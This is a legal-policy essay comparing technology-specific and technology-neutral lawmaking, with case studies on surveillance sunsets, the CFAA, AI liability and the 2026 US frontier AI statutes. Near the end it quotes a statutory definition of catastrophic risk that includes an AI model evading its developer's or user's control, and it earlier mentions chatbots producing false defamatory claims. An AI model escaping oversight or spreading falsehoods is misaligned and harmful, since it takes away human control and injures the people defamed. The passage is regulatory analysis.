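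One of his examples is the elevator. When passenger elevators spread in the late nineteenth century, courts applied the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. Legislatures then added detailed rules on ropes, brakes and operators. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that moved faster than 200 feet per minute (just over two miles per hour). Minnesota required licensed attendants in 1901, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

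Some of these rules look silly now, but other elevator statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors. Dickinson doesn't show that lawsuits alone would have made elevators safe as quickly.

Bennett Moses describes a counterexample from the railroads, where the common law was part of the problem and Congress responded with a law about particular devices. Under a common-law doctrine that American courts applied to railroads from 1842, workers accepted the risks of their jobs and usually could not sue their employers. Air brakes and automatic couplers would later have prevented many deaths, but the railroads had little incentive to install them. Of the 94,787 new freight cars in 1890, only 16,287 had train brakes. In 1893 Congress required certain safety equipment, and railroads that failed to install it could no longer argue that workers had accepted the risks.

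### How existing law would treat AI

Dickinson's most convincing AI example is defamation. ChatGPT produced a false statement that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. In 2025 the activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta, alleging that its AI had falsely placed him at the January 6 riot in Washington.

Defamation law requires that the defendant published a false and damaging statement and, in most cases, was at least careless about it, but it does not require a human author. In a 1983 Georgia case, a telephone company faced liability for a directory that printed a repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear." Following the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, Dickinson concludes that an AI company would be liable if a defective design caused the false statement, or if the company learned of the statement and kept publishing it despite a chance to correct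 the error.

Courts would still have to work out some details. A newspaper can delete an article, but a chatbot generates a new answer each time, so a judge would have to decide what it means for the company to stop publishing. Legislators drafting a chatbot statute would have to answer the same question.

If a faulty design makes a driverless car crash, the manufacturer is liable under existing law. Liability is harder to assign if the car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and nobody can trace the error to a particular engineering decision. Courts could leave the loss with the victim, who may have insurance, or make the manufacturer pay without proof of fault. They could also presume from the accident itself that the manufacturer was careless, and require it to prove otherwise. Dickinson says this presumption was useful in the litigation over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars.

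He also describes the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis's proposal to treat an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for everyone doing the same task, human or AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people do 90% of the driving and cause 2 crashes per million miles, while AI systems do the other 10% and cause 1. The average is 1.9, so a system that causes 1.5 is reasonable. If AI systems later do 90% of the driving, the average falls to 1.1 and the same system is negligent. The standard's advantage over a number fixed by statute is that it gets stricter as the technology improves, without a legislature having to amend it.

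However, Dickinson does not choose among these solutions, which weakens his claim that the law is ready. Leaving the loss with the victim and making the manufacturer pay are opposite policies. Critics of neutral drafting would say that elected legislators should choose between them.

Existing remedies may also work poorly for AI. In *Remedies for Robots*, Lemley and Casey (2019) argue that robots will force courts to rethink many current doctrines. For example, courts often order people and companies to stop doing something and punish them if they disobey, but it can be hard to give a robot such an order.

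Dickinson's third example is "dark patterns," which are website and app designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. Some sites show a countdown timer for a sale with no time limit, or hide a pre-checked box that signs the customer up for a subscription. The common law of fraud covers deliberate lies. For other cases, he relies on the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 and similar state laws, which ban "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" without requiring proof of intent.

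This example therefore supports neutral statutes more than judge-made law. Dickinson accepts broadly worded laws of this kind, which he calls "common law statutes." But they also depend on delegation, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decides which designs to pursue, and he acknowledges that it has limited capacity to police them.

### Why specific statutes may go wrong

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge a central planner needs is scattered among millions of people, who often can't put it into words. Dickinson applies this argument to technology laws. He notes that scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, after at least a century of interest in the question, so legislators can hardly expect to understand generative AI. Nobody knows, for instance, whether a law against political deepfakes prevents enough deception to make up for the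 parodies it discourages.

Judges lack this knowledge too. A court that makes manufacturers pay for every unexplained crash is guessing how its decision will affect the development of safer cars. But it guesses later than a legislature would, and it has the facts of an actual accident.

Another danger is capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over lawmakers or regulators that the rules serve its interests. Dickinson's main example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A real estate developer had funded a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators hurriedly passed their own bill to head it off, relying partly on language from lobbyists. Large companies could also afford to comply more easily than small ones. Dickinson concedes that the act still expanded people's rights.

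The act is a poor example of a technology-specific law, because it covers almost any information that someone could link to a person or household. If anything, it shows that lobbyists can shape neutral laws too. A Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify users' ages fits his argument better. Of two small networks, Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply.

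Dickinson also worries about selective enforcement. No agency can pursue every violation, so officials have to choose targets, and they may choose them for political or personal reasons. General wording gives them more targets to choose from. He cites a 1983 study of the FTC, which enforces one of the most general statutes in American law. The study, by Barry Weingast and Mark Moran, found that the agency's policies shifted as the congressional committees overseeing it changed.

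Dickinson's remaining objection is ossification, the tendency of rules to harden because they are difficult to update. American agencies have to produce so much analysis, and prepare for so many lawsuits, that they often avoid making new rules. A rule against one form of online deception could be useless by the time it takes effect. Dickinson thinks this problem is worst for precise rules and that broad standards cope better with change. However, he also cites Greenberg's account of how badly the 1976 Copyright Act aged despite its neutral wording.

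### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Dickinson's main case study of a law gone wrong is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Congress passed it to stop hackers at a time when few people used computers. It punished people who accessed a computer without authorization or who "exceeded" the access they had. At first it covered a limited group of computers, mainly the government's. In 1996 Congress extended it to any "protected computer," which in practice means any machine connected to the internet. The act also allows private lawsuits.

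As computers became common at work, employers began using the act against employees who had broken company policies. On the broadest reading, someone who logged into a social media account from an office computer might have committed a federal crime. Lower courts disagreed about this reading for years.

The Supreme Court rejected the government's broad reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police officer who had searched a license plate database for personal reasons. The Court held, six to three, that people exceed their authorized access only when they obtain information that is off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. The majority warned that the government's reading would criminalize embellishing an online dating profile.

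The act went wrong mainly because it was broad, not because it names a technology. Congress removed the limit on which computers the act covered and left unclear what counted as authorization. Critics of neutral drafting complain about these same faults. If the act had still covered only government systems, private employers could not have used it in ordinary workplace disputes.

The case is also awkward for someone who trusts the common law, because applying an old general principle to computers would have made the law harsher. In dissent, Justice Thomas supported the broader reading by comparing the act to the common law of property, under which people who have permission to use something can still do wrong by going beyond what the owner allowed.

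One argument against specific wording is that a law can expand as the technology it names spreads. Both FISA's rule on cables and the act came to cover far more than Congress intended for this reason. "Computer" was a fairly narrow word in 1986, and it now includes the phone in almost everyone's pocket. A drafter who follows Ohm's advice and names a technology can't be sure that the law will cover less over time.

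### Verbs instead of nouns

Defining the technology is itself a problem. Casey and Lemley argue in *You Might Be a Robot* (2020) that there may be no right definition of robots or AI, because these technologies are so varied and change so quickly. A definition can be too broad or too narrow. California legislators trying to regulate social media bots defined "bot" so broadly that a person with a smartphone might count as one. Federal vehicle safety standards are based on the assumption that only humans can drive, so they could exclude driverless cars even if those cars drive better than people.

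Nevada had similar trouble with one of the first laws on driverless cars. Nevada Revised Statutes' *Artificial intelligence defined* (2011) describes AI as using computers "to enable a machine to duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings." Read literally, this covers an automated telephone menu. According to the law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Bots of the Internet, Reveal Yourselves!*, luxury carmakers protested that the law's loose definition of autonomous vehicles covered features of their existing cars, and legislators had to rewrite it.

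Casey and Lemley advise lawmakers to regulate behavior ("verbs, not nouns") wherever possible. This works well when the harm is the same whoever causes it. A legislature that wants to stop ticket scalping could limit how many tickets any buyer may purchase, without having to define a bot.

The advice to avoid technology-specific laws is less useful when the technology is the reason for the rule. Many states want companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI instead of a human, according to The Nevada Independent. A legislature can't write that rule without some idea of what AI is. Verbs can also contain hidden assumptions. The word "drive" assumed a human driver, but it seemed neutral until cars could drive themselves.

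If a law has to distinguish robots from people, Casey and Lemley would have courts decide case by case, using six criteria based on how a machine functions. They call this approach "Turing's Razor," after Alan Turing, the computer scientist who avoided defining machine intelligence by asking whether people could tell a machine from a human in conversation. Legislators would avoid writing a bad definition, but a company might learn only in court whether the law applied to its product.

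It also requires judges who understand robots. Calo (2016) concluded in *Robots in American Law* that judges on the whole held poor and increasingly outdated views of robots. This is a problem for Dickinson as well, though he could reply that both sides in a lawsuit have good reason to educate the judge.

As a last resort, Casey and Lemley would accept definitions that are as short-term as possible, and they want regulators rather than legislators to write them. The adjustable computing-power triggers in some AI laws come close to this. But if Dickinson is right about ossification, an agency may find it hard to replace a definition even when everyone agrees it is out of date.

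The Foundation for American Innovation's *nobody knows what a robot is* agrees that definitions based on a robot's physical form will soon make many bills obsolete. The think tank has therefore written a detailed classification of robots, with definitions that legislators can copy into their bills. Shared definitions could prevent careless mistakes like Nevada's, but any mistake in them would spread to every law that used them.

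### A body that reviews the law

Bennett Moses thinks both styles of drafting eventually fail. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, but it wrote the act for digital tapes. When people began copying music over the internet, the owners received nothing under the act for most of those copies.

More general laws can fail too. To keep land open for grazing, some state legislatures let farmers recover for damage by cattle only if they had built a fence that would normally keep cattle out. These laws did not depend on one kind of fence. But barbed wire then made it cheap to enclose large areas, so the same laws no longer kept the land open.

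Bennett Moses therefore relies on institutions to keep the law current. She wants agencies to write the details and courts to interpret statutes according to their purpose. She expected agencies to resolve most ambiguities quickly under *Chevron*, which the Supreme Court has since overruled in *Loper Bright*. She also wants a body such as a law reform commission to check existing law whenever an important technology appears.

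Reviewers using her checklist first identify what the technology makes possible and what it replaces. They ask whether any of the new activities should be banned or restricted. They then list the existing laws and their purposes, and look for laws that made sense only because the old technology existed or the new one did not. For each law, they ask whether it covers the new activities and whether its purpose suggests that it should.

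Genetic testing shows how this might work. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects people who have a disability, but tests can now identify healthy people who are likely to become ill. When Bennett Moses wrote in 2007, the Supreme Court's reading of the act seemed to leave them unprotected if an employer turned them away, even though the reasons for protecting them were similar to those for protecting people with disabilities. A review using her checklist would have revealed this gap. Congress filled it a year later with a separate law on genetic information, so reviewing a general law can lead to a specific one.

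Reviewers can also use the checklist to spot weak arguments for change. Bennett Moses notes that lawmakers sometimes use a new technology as an excuse to change a rule they already disliked. When officials asked Congress to modernize FISA, for example, a reviewer using the checklist would have had to find out how many international calls really went by satellite in 1978.

She rejects a more drastic idea from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who wanted to let judges in effect repeal outdated statutes. Repeal would rarely solve the problem. If a court struck down the Audio Home Recording Act, copyright owners would still receive nothing for copying over the internet.

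The main weakness of her proposal is that a review body can only give advice. She also says her article offers no basis for choosing who should conduct the review, and admits that a rigorous one might take "a professional life-time," though experience would usually narrow the list of laws. Under Ohm's approach, an official who loses a power has a strong reason to go back to the legislature, but a review body can't put similar pressure on legislators. It would probably be most useful when the people who lose protection have little political influence or, as with secret surveillance, do not know about the loss.

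### Specific laws that the critics could accept

None of these critics opposes every specific law. Dickinson wants restrictions to follow demonstrated harm, so that people can experiment until a technology injures someone. The railroad law of 1893 seems to meet this test, because many workers had already died and the common law gave railroads little reason to protect them. Dickinson doesn't discuss that law, and he might have preferred that Congress abolish the railroads' legal defense instead. His test is harder to defend when the first accident could be catastrophic, since the company responsible may be unable to pay for the damage.

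Casey and Lemley's preference for short-term definitions brings them close to Ohm. They distrust definitions because technology soon makes them outdated, and Ohm likes specific laws partly because they become outdated too. But Casey and Lemley would rely on regulators to write the next definition, while Ohm wants officials to have to return to Congress.

Bennett Moses accepts specific wording when technologies differ in ways that matter, as faxes and emails do, or when legislators want to solve a limited problem in one industry. She also accepts it when legislators with different aims can't agree on anything broader. Legislators who disagree about a principle may still agree on what to do about one device, which complicates the claim that vague wording is the natural way to reach a compromise.

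A 2026 Connecticut law on companion chatbots is a useful test. According to The Nevada Independent, it covers chatbots that sustain an ongoing relationship with a human. These chatbots must not be able to interact with anyone under 18 unless they are programmed to guard against encouraging self-destructive behavior and parents have tools to manage their child's use.

Casey and Lemley might tolerate this definition, because it depends on what a chatbot does, not how the software works. Bennett Moses's checklist starts with new relationships of this kind. Dickinson would probably ask why negligence and product liability law are not enough. Connecticut's legislators could answer that a family can usually sue only after a child has been hurt.

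## Whether legislatures return to laws that expire or age

A short-lived law works as intended only if legislators come back to it. If they let it lapse without replacing it, the fallback position applies to everyone. The expiry date also achieves little if they renew the law every few years without much thought.

Legislatures have returned to some technology-specific laws and let others age. Four American laws and one British law with expiry dates received some serious reconsideration, though the deadline was rarely the only cause. An American rule on old emails, which never had an expiry date, shows that a technology-specific law can remain in force long after the facts behind it have changed.

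### The PATRIOT Act powers

Congress wrote much of the surveillance title of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act, sixteen sections in all, to "cease to have effect on December 31, 2005." According to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset*, Congress exempted other sections, including the new pen register definition and the change to cable internet records. These were the two technology-neutral changes discussed earlier, so the sunset never forced legislators to revisit either one.

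A complete lapse of the temporary sections would have removed not only expanded government powers but also a section on civil liability and discipline for privacy violations. Later amendments to a temporary section could also expire with it. In 2002 Congress added two treaty-related crimes to the list of offenses that can justify a wiretap, but it put them in a temporary paragraph, perhaps without meaning them to expire.

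The first deadline led to real changes. Both houses passed renewal bills in July 2005, then got stuck on the secrecy rules for certain FBI demands for records. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 sections permanent in March 2006, as Yeh and Doyle (2006) describe in *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*. It set a new deadline at the end of 2009 for the other two sections and a related power from 2004:

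- Roving wiretaps follow a target who changes phones.
- Section 215 orders require someone to hand over business records or any other "tangible thing."
- The "lone wolf" provision allows surveillance of a foreign terrorism suspect without evidence linking the suspect to a group or government.

Congress also added safeguards. For example, a senior FBI official had to approve Section 215 requests for library or medical records, and people who received an order could challenge it before a judge.

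The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing Surveillance Laws in An Era of Sunset Provisions* points out that sunsets make it hard to say whether a new law increases or reduces privacy, because the old law returns when the new one expires. The 2006 law, for example, protected privacy better than the 2001 act had, but less well than the older law that would have returned without it.

Congress then extended the three remaining powers four times without changing their substance. In September 2009 the Justice Department acknowledged that it had not yet used the lone wolf provision in any investigation, but Congress kept renewing it.

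The extension of May 2011 was especially rushed. With the powers due to expire at midnight, the Senate put the extension into an unrelated small business bill, and the House passed it at 7:56 pm. President Obama was abroad, so a machine signed it for him. In *The Virtue of Sunsets?*, Lynch (2017), a former senior lawyer for the House Judiciary Committee, counted at least seven House votes in 2011 on the expiring powers.

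Since 2006 the government had also been using Section 215 to collect records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The public learned about this in 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The three powers expired on June 1, 2015, and a day later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored them until December 2019 but ended bulk collection. An order now had to name something specific, such as a person, account or device, and could not cover everyone in a state or every customer of a telephone company.

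The reform of Section 215 is the best evidence that an express sunset can change a law. Lynch, who generally dislikes sunsets, thinks the bulk collection program might have survived without the deadline. But Just Security's *Sunsets Need Sunshine* argues that the reform also needed Snowden's disclosures, since Congress had already renewed Section 215 seven times.

The three powers lapsed again in March 2020, after a three-month extension. The House had passed a bill to restore them with new limits, and the Senate passed an amended version in May, but the two houses never agreed on a final text. In April 2024, the Congressional Research Service still listed the powers as expired.

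Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, explains that when the newer powers lapsed, the part of FISA that covers business records went back to its text of October 25, 2001. That text is fairly strict and names particular types of business. In new investigations, the FBI can use it to demand records only from common carriers, storage facilities, vehicle rental companies and public accommodations such as hotels. The FBI also needs specific facts linking the person to a foreign power. A grandfather clause lets agents keep using the newer powers in investigations that began before the lapse.

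The government may also have had less reason to fight for these powers by 2020. The NSA announced in 2018 that it was deleting three years of call records because of technical irregularities. In 2019 newspapers reported that it was considering ending the call records program.

### Section 702

Section 702, which covers foreigners' communications collected from American companies, grew out of a temporary law. Congress passed the Protect America Act in August 2007 for six months, extended it by 15 days, and let it lapse in February 2008. Congress created Section 702 that July, with an expiry date at the end of 2012.

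The first renewal, which the Senate passed on December 28, 2012, three days before the deadline, changed only the expiration date, moving it to the end of 2017. After a short extension, Congress renewed the power in January 2018 for almost six years. That renewal also required the FBI to get a court order before reading Americans' messages in some ordinary criminal investigations.

Congress passed another short extension of Section 702 in the annual defense bill, keeping it in force into April 2024. It then renewed the law for two years, adding restrictions on the FBI's searches for Americans' messages but also expanding the government's power through the broader definition of a service provider described above. The Senate narrowly missed its midnight deadline, causing a brief lapse, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

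In 2026 Congress could not agree on a renewal of FISA Section 702. Members mainly disagreed over whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. The House rejected both an 18-month extension without changes and a five-year extension with some changes, according to *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026). Two short extensions then moved the expiry date from April to June 12.

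On June 5, seven Republican senators joined Democrats to block a renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), as CBS News reported in *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On June 11, the House rejected a short extension, which needed a two-thirds majority, by 198 to 218. Nineteen Republicans opposed it and only seven Democrats supported it, according to DeCamp (2026) in *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*. House members then left for a recess, and Section 702 lapsed at the end of the next day.

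Members were partly arguing about other things, including who should oversee the intelligence agencies, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*. The privacy group EPIC (2026) blamed the Republican leadership for refusing to allow votes on proposed reforms. If EPIC is right, the deadline brought the law back to the House floor, but members did not get to vote on the reforms that divided them.

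The surveillance continued after the lapse because a special court approves the program for a year at a time, and its March 2026 approval remains valid until March 2027. Government officials say that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the program, according to Michigan Public (2026), so an immediate shutdown would probably have forced Congress to act quickly. Instead, the government still has most of what it wants, and opponents have not yet won the protections they asked for.

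In November 2026 the heads of the intelligence community, the Justice Department and the CIA asked Congress to restore FISA Section 702. Two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, wanted to renew it before the newly elected Congress took over, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Privacy advocates objected that this ignored the will of the voters, and they opposed putting the renewal into the defense bill, which Congress has to pass every year. Congress had still not restored the law in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

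### The 2015 cybersecurity law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with the government or each other. It defines this information in fairly general terms, such as a method of defeating a security control, so it can cover attacks that nobody had thought of in 2015. The Act expired on September 30, 2025 under its sunset clause, which shows that legislators can set an end date for a technology-neutral law.

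Few people in Congress seem to have wanted the law to end, but it lapsed anyway when the government shut down the next day. Congress restored it in the bill that reopened the government in November 2025, but only until the end of January 2026. It has since lapsed a second time, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A funding bill in September 2026 moved the expiration date again, to December 11, as DiMolfetta reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

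None of these extensions changed how the law works. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The expiry date gives him leverage, because he would need a majority to change a permanent law.

Meanwhile, companies cannot be sure that their protection will last, so lawyers advising them on whether to share information have to consider what happens if Congress misses the next deadline. Repeated short extensions are probably a poor fit for a law that depends on companies volunteering information.

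### Britain's Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act

Britain's Parliament also passed the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014 in a hurry, taking only days in July. In April the European Union's highest court had struck down the EU directive that required telephone and internet companies to keep traffic data, and the British government wanted to keep the requirement. The Act let a minister order a company to retain traffic data for up to 12 months.

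Because they had so little time, the main parties agreed that the act would expire on December 31, 2016. The act also required the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, the lawyer David Anderson, to examine the whole subject. Anderson published *A Question of Trust* in June 2015. He called the state of the law "undemocratic, unnecessary and – in the long run – intolerable," and recommended replacing it with a single comprehensible act.

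Two other bodies published reviews in 2015, and a committee of both houses examined a draft bill. The Investigatory Powers Act became law in November 2016, a month before the deadline. It gave judges a new role in approving warrants, a change people had wanted for years.

The act also expanded the government's powers by letting ministers require companies to keep "internet connection records," which can show the websites or services a device has contacted but generally not the particular pages. This kept the old distinction between a site and its pages, but companies could now be made to keep much more data about sites. Parliament made the act permanent and required the government to report on how it was working after about five and a half years.

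Parliament had thus replaced a rushed act on time and after long public discussion, as supporters of temporary laws hope legislatures will. People who had expected reconsideration to reduce surveillance were disappointed. Some of them had more success in court, where judges in London and Luxembourg found fault with the 2014 act before it expired.

### The assault weapons ban

The US ban on assault weapons is an example of a specific law that people tried to escape by redesigning a product. Congress passed the ban in September 1994 with a ten-year limit. It prohibited the manufacture and sale of certain semiautomatic guns by name, including the Colt AR-15 and the TEC-9 pistol, as well as "copies or duplicates" of them.

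The law also banned other guns by their features. A semiautomatic rifle with a detachable magazine was illegal if it had at least two features from a list of five, which included a folding stock, a pistol grip, a bayonet mount and a flash suppressor. A manufacturer could keep the pistol grip, remove the bayonet mount and flash suppressor, and sell a rifle that worked almost exactly as before. Colt sold a modified AR-15 under another name. The maker of the TEC-9 sold a version called the AB-10, in which "AB" reportedly stood for "after ban."

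Congress had roughly followed Ohm's advice to describe a technology more generally than by brand name. The description still failed, because most of the listed features had little to do with how dangerous the gun was. The act's separate ban on magazines holding more than ten rounds was harder to design around, since it limited what a shooter could do. But people could still own and sell the millions of magazines made before the ban.

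*An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, 2004) found that criminals used the banned guns less often after 1994, but these guns had accounted for only about 2% to 8% of gun crimes before the ban. Koper concluded that renewing the ban would probably have a small effect on gun violence, perhaps too small to measure reliably.

Congress had this evidence before the federal assault weapons ban expired in September 2004, but it did not pass a better law. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year extension to another bill, then rejected the whole bill. The House never voted on renewal. Because nothing replaced the ban, manufacturers could go back to selling the original designs.

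Legislators did return to the subject much later. A 2013 bill would have banned any rifle with even one listed military feature, which would have made redesign harder, but it failed in the Senate. The House narrowly passed a new ban in 2022, and the Senate did not take it up. Gun makers' redesigns had weakened the original law within a year or two, which amounted to a de facto sunset, but Congress did not pass a replacement then or after the law formally expired.

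### The 180-day email rule

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 requires police to get a warrant for an email that a provider has stored for 180 days or less. For email stored longer, the act lets them use a subpoena or a court order that is easier to obtain than a warrant.

The rule giving less protection to messages stored for more than six months made some sense in 1986, when most people downloaded their messages and anything left on a company's computer that long looked abandoned. People now leave years of email with their providers, so the rule applies to most of it. The rule never had a de facto sunset, because people moved toward the kind of storage it covers.

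Congress did not give the rule an expiry date, and it is still in the statute after forty years. Legislators have had trouble changing it even though hardly anyone defends it. In 2013 a Justice Department official told Congress that there was no principled basis for the 180-day distinction. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 for a bill that would have required a warrant for all stored email. The bill's Senate sponsors withdrew it after colleagues tried to attach new FBI powers, and a second House bill in 2017 never passed the Senate.

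A court has done more to protect old email than Congress has. In 2010 the Sixth Circuit held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for the contents of a person's email, however old it is. The ruling was binding in only four states, but large providers began asking for warrants nationwide. This supports Ohm's confidence in the Constitution as a fallback. But the ruling came 24 years after the statute, and someone who reads only the statute will still misunderstand what the police may do.

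### Whether expiry dates improve deliberation

| Law | Original expiry date | What legislators did | Change in substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault weapons ban (1994) | September 2004 | Let it expire | No replacement |
| PATRIOT Act powers (2001) | End of 2005 | Made most permanent and renewed three until they lapsed in 2020 | New safeguards in 2006, end of bulk collection in 2015 |
| Section 702 (2008) | End of 2012 | Renewed it until it lapsed in June 2026 | New limits in 2018, new limits and a broader reach in 2024 |
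| UK data retention act (2014) | End of 2016 | Replaced it with a permanent act | More oversight and broader powers |
| Cybersecurity law (2015) | September 2025 | Let it lapse and restored it for short periods | None |
| 180-day email rule (1986) | None | Failed to pass two House bills | None |

Counting short extensions, Congress renewed some or all of the PATRIOT Act powers nine times and Section 702 seven times. Only four of those sixteen renewals, in 2006, 2015, 2018 and 2024, made important changes. The others mostly postponed the expiration date, often in bills on other subjects.

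A short extension can still be worthwhile if legislators use the time to negotiate. Congress passed two short extensions in late 2005 and early 2006, which led to new safeguards by March 2006. The extensions of 2009 to 2011 led only to more extensions, and the program that caused the later scandal ran throughout that period.

In *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, Emily Berman (2013) argued that expiry dates had failed to produce a meaningful second look at laws passed after September 11. Supporters of expiry dates assume that the crisis will be over by the time a law expires, but it may not be, and the president has great influence over counterterrorism policy throughout. Berman also argued that a sunset clause can help pass a law that then becomes entrenched, because legislators who worry that the law is harsh may vote for it if it is temporary.

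The 14 PATRIOT Act sections that became permanent in 2006 fit Berman's argument well. John Finn's earlier *Sunset Clauses and Democratic Deliberation* (2010) also found that expiry dates in antiterrorism laws tend to produce less deliberation than their supporters promise. But Finn and Berman both wrote before Snowden's disclosures. Since then, Congress has ended bulk collection and let two sets of surveillance powers lapse, which neither would have had much reason to expect.

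Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, is more optimistic and treats the debates over Section 702 as evidence that sunsets work. She compares laws that expire with the 2001 authorization to use military force against those responsible for September 11, which had no expiry date and was relied on by later presidents for years. In her view, a sunset would almost certainly have led Congress to write a narrower and more accurate authorization over time. This is a guess about what Congress would have done, and Berman's account of the president's influence is a reason to doubt it.

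Lynch gives a more practical reason to value deadlines. Intelligence programs are technical and mostly secret, and many members of Congress learn how they work only when they have to vote on them. When she wrote in February 2017, the House Judiciary Committee was about to hold its first hearing on Section 702 in a year, with renewal due that December. But each time Congress misses or nearly misses a deadline, intelligence agencies have to prepare to shut down a program, which takes time and money.

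In *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), a study of temporary tax provisions, Rebecca Kysar objected that expiry dates give interest groups a reason to keep lobbying and give politicians repeated chances to ask them for support. Gersen, by contrast, saw the return of lobbyists as an advantage.

The cybersecurity law gives Kysar some support. Starks reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026) that major business groups were campaigning for a ten-year renewal in November 2026. DiMolfetta reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) that banks and utilities were among those that wanted to extend the protections through 2035. These companies may be right about the law's value, but they have had to spend more than a year asking for something that most legislators apparently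 already supported.

Six laws are too few to show how often sunsets work. Legislatures also tend to put expiry dates on controversial laws, which they might have reconsidered anyway, and nobody can know what would have happened in 2015 without the deadline or without Snowden's disclosures. Most of these laws concern national security, where secrecy makes public debate unusually hard. The cases can still disprove simple claims, such as that legislatures always renew temporary laws or that an expiry date guarantees a proper review.

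These examples are even weaker evidence about de facto sunsets. Only the assault weapons ban lost much of its effect because people changed the technology, and Congress did not repair it. Ohm's own example, the pen register law, is more encouraging because Congress rewrote it after people moved to the internet. The difference may be that the Justice Department kept asking for a new pen register law, while gun makers were content with the gap they had found in the ban.

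The cases also suggest that a sunset works better when someone has to gather evidence before the deadline. Of the five temporary laws, the British one had the clearest link between its expiry and an independent review of the whole subject, and Parliament replaced it on time with a law it had examined at length. A de facto sunset has no date, so a legislature that relies on one would need another way to start the review.

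## How frontier AI statutes combine specific and general wording

A frontier AI statute imposes duties on developers of the most capable or most expensively trained AI models. As of December 2026, four are in force or about to take effect. California's SB 53 has applied since January, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. In Europe, the Commission gained the power on August 2, 2026 to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

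All four laws use an exact number to help decide which models they cover, but describe the dangers in much looser language. None has an expiry date, so they will keep up with the technology only if officials or legislators update them.

### Which developers the state laws cover

The three American laws share most of their definitions. SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A legal trigger of this kind is called a compute threshold.

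The model must also be a "foundation model." This more general term means a model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A model trained only on protein data might not qualify, however much computation its developer used.

Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish basic information about it before release and report serious incidents to the state. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Only large developers face civil penalties for breaking these rules.

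The revenue test spares small companies, but revenue is a poor indicator of what a company can build. A start-up could raise $2 billion from investors and train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP before selling anything. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not need a safety framework.

New York's original law would probably have covered that start-up. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Under a separate test, a smaller model counted as a frontier model if its developer had spent at least $5 million distilling it from an existing frontier model, which means training it to reproduce the larger model's abilities.

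Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original bill lacked "adequate specificity" and signed amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), omits the distillation trigger.

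### What the general terms leave open

The state laws all define "catastrophic risk" in the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
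- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

Like the local surveillance ordinances described earlier, this definition combines general wording with a list, but here the list limits what the general wording covers. Suppose doctors at a hospital network rely on a model's faulty advice and 60 patients die. The risk of this would not be a catastrophic risk under the law, because the doctors were overseeing the model and it never escaped anyone's control.

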